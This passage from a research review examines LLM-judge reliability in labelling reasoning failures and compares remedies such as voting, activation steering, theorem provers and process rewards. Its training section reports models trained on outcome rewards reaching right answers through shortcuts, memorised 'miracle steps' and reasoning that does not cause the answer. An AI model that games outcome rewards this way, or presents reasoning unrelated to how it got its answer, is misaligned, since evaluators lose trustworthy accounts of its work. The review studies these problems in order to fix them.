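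The judge and the reviewers had worked from different instructions. The judge's definition also covered parts of a problem that the model had "invented". The judge had to look for evidence of every kind of failure, which may encourage finding some. It saw no example and had to compare the response with the reference answer. When Beesetty gave the judge model the reviewers' instructions, its agreement with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 responses that both labelled definitely. The instructions were therefore the main problem, but the experiment changed them all at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

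The figure for agreement between people may slightly overstate how well they agree. Both sets of reviewers, and the judge in its second attempt, used the same example, so they may have interpreted the definition in the same narrow way. The figure also excludes the unclear cases. Counting all of those as Collapse lowers the agreement between people to 0.467, which is still far above either set's agreement with the original judge.

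A second judge model would not have revealed the problem. Given the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Claude at 0.333 on the 121 responses and with the reviewers at no more than 0.090. An evaluator who compared only the two models might have concluded that the category was somewhat vague, with no reason to suspect the instructions.

### Translation errors that looked like reasoning errors

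The judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Beesetty traced much of the difference to one problem, which appeared in two versions. In English, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the question asks what percentage of all puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit the spots from this description. The reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%, but a model that reads the translation correctly gets 99 out of 900, or 11%.

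All twelve models scored zero on this problem in both languages. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed responses as Collapse, while the two sets of reviewers gave that label to four and eight. One reviewer noted, without being asked, that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention their spots. A wrong answer key seems to have led the judge to find flaws in valid reasoning, which is answer confirmation bias in reverse.

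Outside the set of problems that includes this one, the judge used the Collapse label only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers did. Kappa was still only 0.180, so the translations explain much of the difference in how often the judge used the label, but not the disagreement about which responses should get it.

The study's 2,316 records come from only eight school word-problem structures, repeated with different numbers and in different languages. It tested one category with one original set of judge instructions. It shows that a failure taxonomy can go wrong in these ways, but not how often other taxonomies do.

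### Other taxonomies

Other studies also find that labellers agree more about answers than about errors. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.880 between people and a judge model on scoring answers. Agreement was only about 0.45 to 0.52 on grading the quality of a taxonomy, although it reached 0.80 for well-defined categories.

Human labellers sometimes disagree too. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled models' answers to riddles from their own cultures. Pairs of labellers reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether answers were correct, but only 0.31 on which of 13 finer response types applied, or 0.41 with partial credit for similar types. They often disagreed about whether an answer was "hallucinated" or named the wrong thing in the right category. Better instructions for a judge model can't fix a boundary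 that people don't agree on, so Nguyen and colleagues use the types only for description.

Sharper definitions may help. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted 536 failures of AI agent teams into categories. They agreed least on a category involving repeated or stalled progress, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.374. The researchers then wrote an explicit rule for deciding such cases.

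Oladri and colleagues had the opposite problem from Nguyen and colleagues. Two people labelled 300 responses using the six categories, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.906. But a judge model labelled the full set of 30,000, and when the researchers ran two judge passes on 600 responses, the labels matched only 71.3% of the time. The table shows the agreement for each category.

| Category | Responses | Agreement between judge passes |
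|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 227 | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | 73 | 82.2% |
| Skipped steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| False premise accepted | 85 | 38.8% |
| Continued past the right result | 13 | 7.7% |
| Early error that spread | 36 | 0% |

The last row undermines one of the study's main findings. Oladri and colleagues compressed models by storing their numbers less precisely. They report that in one small model, the share of wrong answers with an early error that spread fell from 15.8% to almost none, while the share with skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. The change may be real, but it could also come from how the judge model sorted borderline cases. The researchers do mark the category as less certain. The agreement between two people shows that the category is usable, but not that the judge model labeled the other 29,700 responses accurately.

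### Correcting a grader's bias

If a judge model's errors are systematic, telling it about them may help. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) tested this on PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have graded each step. GPT-5-mini graded the steps as correct or incorrect and sorted them into six types, such as computation and verification. The researchers then summarised in plain words how its grades differed from the human ones. The summary included, for example, the fact that GPT-5-mini had rated 83.1% of steps correct when the true figure was 91.3%, and that it was especially strict with computation. GPT-5-mini then graded 1,000 steps again with this summary in its prompt.

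Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, and the gap between the share of steps it called sound and the true share shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. But 91.6% of the steps were sound, so a grader that approved everything would have scored 91.6% without catching a single error. The published scores imply these counts:

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |
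| Sound steps wrongly rejected, out of 916 | 144 | 76 |

After the feedback, GPT-5-mini rejected fewer sound steps but still missed about four-fifths of the unsound ones. On a sample with equal numbers of each, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. In signal detection terms, the feedback mainly shifted the model's criterion for calling a step unsound. Rereading the steps had some value, because changing grades at random to match the true rates nearly halved the score for detecting errors.

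The step types are less reliable than the grades. A second model, GLM-5.2, classified 200 of the steps and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 52% of them (kappa = 0.42). It agreed with 94% of GPT-5-mini's strategy labels and 91% of its computation labels, but only 27% of its restatement labels and 12% of its verification labels. No people labelled the step types, so nobody knows which model was more accurate.

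The finding that GPT-5-mini is too strict with verification steps therefore concerns a category that the second model hardly recognised. Murugaboopathy and colleagues show that the finding holds when they reassign 30% of the types at random, but this is a weak test because two models that classify verification differently will disagree systematically. The improvement in grading doesn't depend on the types, since telling GPT-5-mini only about its overall strictness worked about as well as giving it the full summary.

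### Four checks before comparing models

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares rates of failure between models:

1. **Change the order of the tests.** If a different category comes first, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order, such as the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse. This needs only the labels already collected.
2. **Report the overlap.** The share of failures that fit several categories limits how much a single label for each can mean.
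3. **Have people label a sample, including the hard cases.** Beesetty's first reviews, from six languages, showed almost no difference between the judge and the reviewers in how often they found Collapse. The languages that came back first were those in which the models did best.
4. **Trace one-sided disagreements to particular items.** If the judge uses a label much more often than people do, read the questions where they differ, because the fault may lie in the benchmark.

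The third check works best when two people label each response. If they disagree, as Nguyen and colleagues' labellers did, the category needs a clearer definition. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge or its instructions need improving.

This evidence is stronger against unvalidated labelling than against the taxonomies themselves. People could apply Collapse fairly consistently, and so could a judge model once it had the same instructions. But the taxonomies cause some of the problem. When a failure fits two definitions equally well, even a reliable labeller can't give it a meaningful single label. A taxonomy that allows several labels removes the need to choose one.

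An imperfect judge can still rank models correctly if it makes the same mistakes at the same rates on all of them. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of true Collapses and wrongly applies the label to 20% of other failures. If the true shares for two models are 30% and 50%, the measured shares will be 38% and 50%. The difference shrinks, but the order is right. Now suppose both models have a true share of 30%, but the judge wrongly applies the label to 40% of the second model's other failures, perhaps because that model writes longer traces. The measured shares will then be 38% and 52%. To rule this out, people would have to label enough responses from each model to compare the judge's error rates, and Beesetty's 179 come to about 15 per model.

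## Which remedies work for which kind of error

Sorting errors into kinds is laborious, and the main practical reason to do it is to choose a remedy. A model that makes random slips should need a different remedy from one that follows a faulty rule, even if the two are equally accurate. Majority voting is the clearest example, because we can work out which models it can help by arithmetic alone.

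### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer counts. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on every yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent. The majority of five votes is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.897.

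Taking the majority of five independent votes raises accuracy from 75% to about 90%. A reasoner who always applies the same faulty rule casts five identical votes, so voting doesn't improve its accuracy. On a question where the wrong answer is the more likely one, voting lowers accuracy, and adding votes makes the model more consistently wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of five votes is right 32% of the time and the majority of 25 votes only 15%.

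The table compares three models that all start at 75%.

| Model | One attempt | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time on every question | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Always right on 75% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Right 90% of the time on 75% of questions, 30% on the rest | 75% | 78% | 75% |

With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. This share is a better guide to the benefit of voting than error-incoherence, and an evaluator with an answer key can estimate it from repeated attempts. For example, variance makes up nearly half (0.48) of the third model's squared error, yet even a very large number of votes wouldn't raise its accuracy.

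### Averaging attempts and thinking longer

Hägele and colleagues tested a close relative of voting in the Hot Mess study. They put each GPQA question to o4-mini 320 times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, E, and the bias stayed the same:

error = bias² + variance / E.

Statistical theory predicts this result for independent attempts, so the experiment mainly confirms the theory. For the two 90% accurate models in the bias–variance example, averaging nine attempts would cut Model A's error from 0.20 to 0.04 but leave Model B's at 0.20. Unlike averaging, voting selects the most common answer, which can move the typical answer towards the truth or away from it.

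Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models. Hägele and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself, but they couldn't check this because the developers don't publish how the budgets work.

Repeating a task is harder for agents than for models that answer questions. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

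### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

Voting multiplies the compute needed for every answer, so it would be useful to know in advance where it will help. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single reasoning trace whether the final answer would be wrong. They calculated five measures of uncertainty from the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, such as the gap between the two highest, and trained a simple classifier on these measures. They gave the classifier measures from either the whole trace or only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens.

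Thoria and colleagues call the pattern "committed failure" if the classifier works best on an opening part of the trace, and "persistent uncertainty" if it works best on the whole trace. They interpret committed failure as a model settling on a wrong path early, after which the rest of the trace only adds noise. Voting should help with persistent uncertainty but not with committed failure, where the model would repeat its mistake.

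They applied this to 23 settings, most of them pairings of a model with a benchmark, and classed 14 as committed and nine as persistent. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 14 committed settings were bound to pass. A setting counted as committed only if its best opening beat the whole trace, which was also the prediction for committed settings. Choosing the best of up to six openings also favours the openings by chance. In 11 of the 14, the margin of error for the opening's advantage included zero. The average advantage was only 0.013 on PR-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier finds failures without raising false alarms (1 is perfect).

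Thoria and colleagues also tested whether the distinction could reduce computation. They ranked the GPQA questions by the model's confidence in one attempt, then skipped a 15-attempt vote on those with the highest confidence, aiming to skip only questions that the vote would get right. With Gemma4-31B, a committed case, they could skip 30% of the questions without skipping any of the 20 that the vote got wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B, a persistent case, they could skip only 20%. At 30%, they would have skipped two of the 24 questions that Qwen's vote got wrong, so the difference between the models depends on just two questions.

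A second test, if anything, went against the theory. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, agreement between its attempts does little to reveal the error, so adding the uncertainty measures should help most with committed failures. But they improved the prediction of failures least for Gemma (by 0.026 on PR-AUC, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for two persistent Qwen models), and none of the three gains was clearly different from zero. The study suggests that a model's confidence can save some sampling, but it doesn't show that knowing the type of failure adds anything to that confidence.

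### Steering a model away from content effects

Voting can't remove a content effect if believability biases every attempt in the same direction. One alternative is activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes (its activations) while it reads the problem. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried it on eight small models in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They took a model's average activations on syllogisms it had judged correctly, subtracted the average on those it had misjudged, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations when it judged new syllogisms.

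With no examples in the prompt, steering with a fixed multiple reduced the content effect in six of the eight models. Accuracy did not always improve, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 85.0% to 83.3%. The method failed on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and Valentino and colleagues found that a positive multiple made the models more accurate on invalid arguments, while a negative one made them more accurate on valid arguments. Fixed steering mostly shifted the response criterion, which can correct a bias towards one answer but not a bias that changes with the conclusion.

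K-CAST therefore varies the steering multiple for each argument. It compares the activations for a new argument with those for labelled training arguments. If the most similar ones are mostly valid, it steers in the direction that helps with valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 percentage points. However, K-CAST in effect classifies the argument as valid or invalid and then steers the model towards that answer. The result shows that the activations contain usable information about validity, but it is weaker evidence that steering has removed the influence of belief from the model's own reasoning.

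A newer method makes the model process "all flowers need water" more like "all X need Y". In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the activations for the abstract version from those for the ordinary one. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between items where logic and belief agree and items where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap would score 56. Across six models, the method raised the average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0, compared with 95.9 for training the models on syllogisms and 72.0 for prompting them to reason step by step.

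The steered models were also 4% to 17% more accurate on ordinary English syllogisms than the unsteered models were on the abstract versions. Removing content shouldn't have achieved that by itself. Training used validity labels and, as targets, only abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly, so the networks probably learned something about validity too.

Steering has limits and side effects. The score rose only from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and steering harmed answers on factual subjects more than those on formal logic and algebra. In the earlier study, it lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on another deduction test from 62.2% to 52.2%. Developers can switch steering off for other tasks, but they then need to recognise which tasks call for it.

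### Translating the problem into formal logic

The other approach uses a program to judge validity. Kartáč and colleagues had a model with 4 billion parameters translate each sentence of a syllogism into logical notation, then passed the result to Prover9, a theorem prover. The table lists this alongside the other remedies. Every row uses SemEval's definition of the content effect, which also includes bias towards one answer. The models and test sets differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

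| Remedy | Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| K-CAST steering | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |
| Logical notation and Prover9 | Qwen3-4B | 84.2% → 95.8% | 14.7 → 2.3 |
| Standard form and a rule table | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% → 100% | 2.1 → 0 |

The improvement depended on the prover. When Kartáč and colleagues had the small model judge the translated formulas instead, its accuracy was 79.2% and its content effect was 20.2, both worse than when it judged the original sentences. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so the model could still see what the argument was about. The quality of the translation also mattered. When the model wrote in Prover9's notation instead of the more familiar LaTeX, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors and accuracy fell to 86.0%.

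The last row comes from Muhamad and colleagues, who had Gemini rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A" and then looked up whether the form was valid. This method scored perfectly, but the model had made few errors without it, and Gemini's original content effect was no larger than chance would produce.

Ordinary training can work as well. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 23,500 syllogisms, balanced so that believability did not predict validity. Every version scored 100% on the English test, including one trained without a penalty for bias. On a harder task with twelve languages and irrelevant premises, no version exceeded 89.1%.

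No one has tested steering and a prover on the same model and the same arguments, so we can't tell from the figures which is better. The choice between them may depend more on what each requires. Steering needs access to a model's activations, which outside users of proprietary models don't have. A prover works with any model, but only on problems that can be expressed in formal logic.

### Training on answers or on steps

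The obvious remedy for right answers with invalid reasoning is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early DeepMind study, compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose one either by majority vote or with a reward model trained to predict from the steps whether the final answer would be right.

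| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy but different reasoning, and an outcome-only metric does not detect that difference. The last column is imprecise because it is based on 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

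The reward model was trained using only final answers, yet its predictions matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched the answers. Rewarding a model for scoring well with this reward model, still without training on human solutions, cut the last column to 5.5%. Feedback on answers can therefore improve reasoning indirectly, at least on simple problems where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

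*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar case for newer models. It replaces pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and correct reasoning. A judge model checks the reasoning several times to decide whether it is correct. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning on the training problems, but this isn't guaranteed to carry over to other problems.

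Rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning only when it is right more often than the shortcut. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and half use a shortcut. If sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 30%, then 75% of the rewarded attempts are sound, and training will favour them. If the shortcut is also right 90% of the time, only half of the rewarded attempts are sound, and training will not favour them.

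Evidence from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) fits the second case on many tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the final answers to 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, made the model answer, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question, and checked whether its two answers matched.

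Training raised accuracy, but the reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency for the second model fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Neither measure tests validity, since a model may write a valid derivation of an answer it already knew. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: a little prior training on good reasoning traces, or an extra reward for the two measures. The extra reward kept accuracy about the same.

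Step scores can also filter the training data. In *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training* (Ye et al., 2025), Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers. Discarding the half of the right answers with the worst step scores removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter lowers the flawed share only from about 26% to 18%.

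In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a larger improvement. They first identified six types of faulty reasoning behind a small Qwen3 model's right answers. These included numerical coincidence, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and the "miracle step", where the correct result appears without a derivation. When the model had to answer the miracle-step problems without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers.

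They then trained the model with a reward that penalised such faults, using a separate rubric for each problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, they counted the problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The share was 26.7% after training on answers alone and 62.6% after training with rubrics. Miracle steps became 71% less common. The share of problems with at least one right answer, whatever the reasoning, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. By contrast, when Ren and colleagues only instructed models to avoid shortcuts, better reasoning came with some loss of right answers.

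### Whether the diagnosis improves the choice

A remedy's success does not by itself show that the diagnosis was useful. Researchers also have to compare choosing the remedy by diagnosis with applying the same remedy to every case. K-CAST passes this test for Llama 3.2 3B, because no fixed setting helped but choosing the direction for each argument did. However, making K-CAST's diagnosis is nearly the same as answering the question the model was asked.

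In a comparison closer to everyday use, Akinfaderin and Diallo found that using a logic solver selectively was clearly better than using it everywhere. Five language-model classifiers voted on 960 syllogisms, and the solver, Z3, decided the 76 cases where the vote was three to two, on the theory that close votes reveal content effects. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. When Z3 also decided the four-to-one votes, accuracy fell to 91.7%, and when it decided every case, to 74.7%, because of translation errors.

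The advantage over voting alone is less certain. Z3 overturned 30 verdicts, 19 correctly and 11 wrongly, a difference that chance could easily produce. Accuracy rose on both types of invalid argument and fell on both types of valid argument, which suggests that Z3 mainly offset the voters' tendency to answer "valid" rather than correcting a content effect. The content effect was only about 0.8 points before Z3 and 0.4 after, by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula, which ignores that tendency. Cases where all five voters made the same mistake never reached Z3.

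Diagnosing the kind of error plausibly helps with training, but this is unproven. Mang and colleagues used their types of faulty reasoning to design the rubrics. Training with those rubrics beat answer-only training, but that doesn't show that the types were necessary. Rubrics that only required a complete derivation might have done as well.

Sometimes the same remedy works for different kinds of error. In the Novel Operator Test, a prompt that made models look up every step helped both models that had skipped the reasoning and models that had reasoned correctly but misreported the result.
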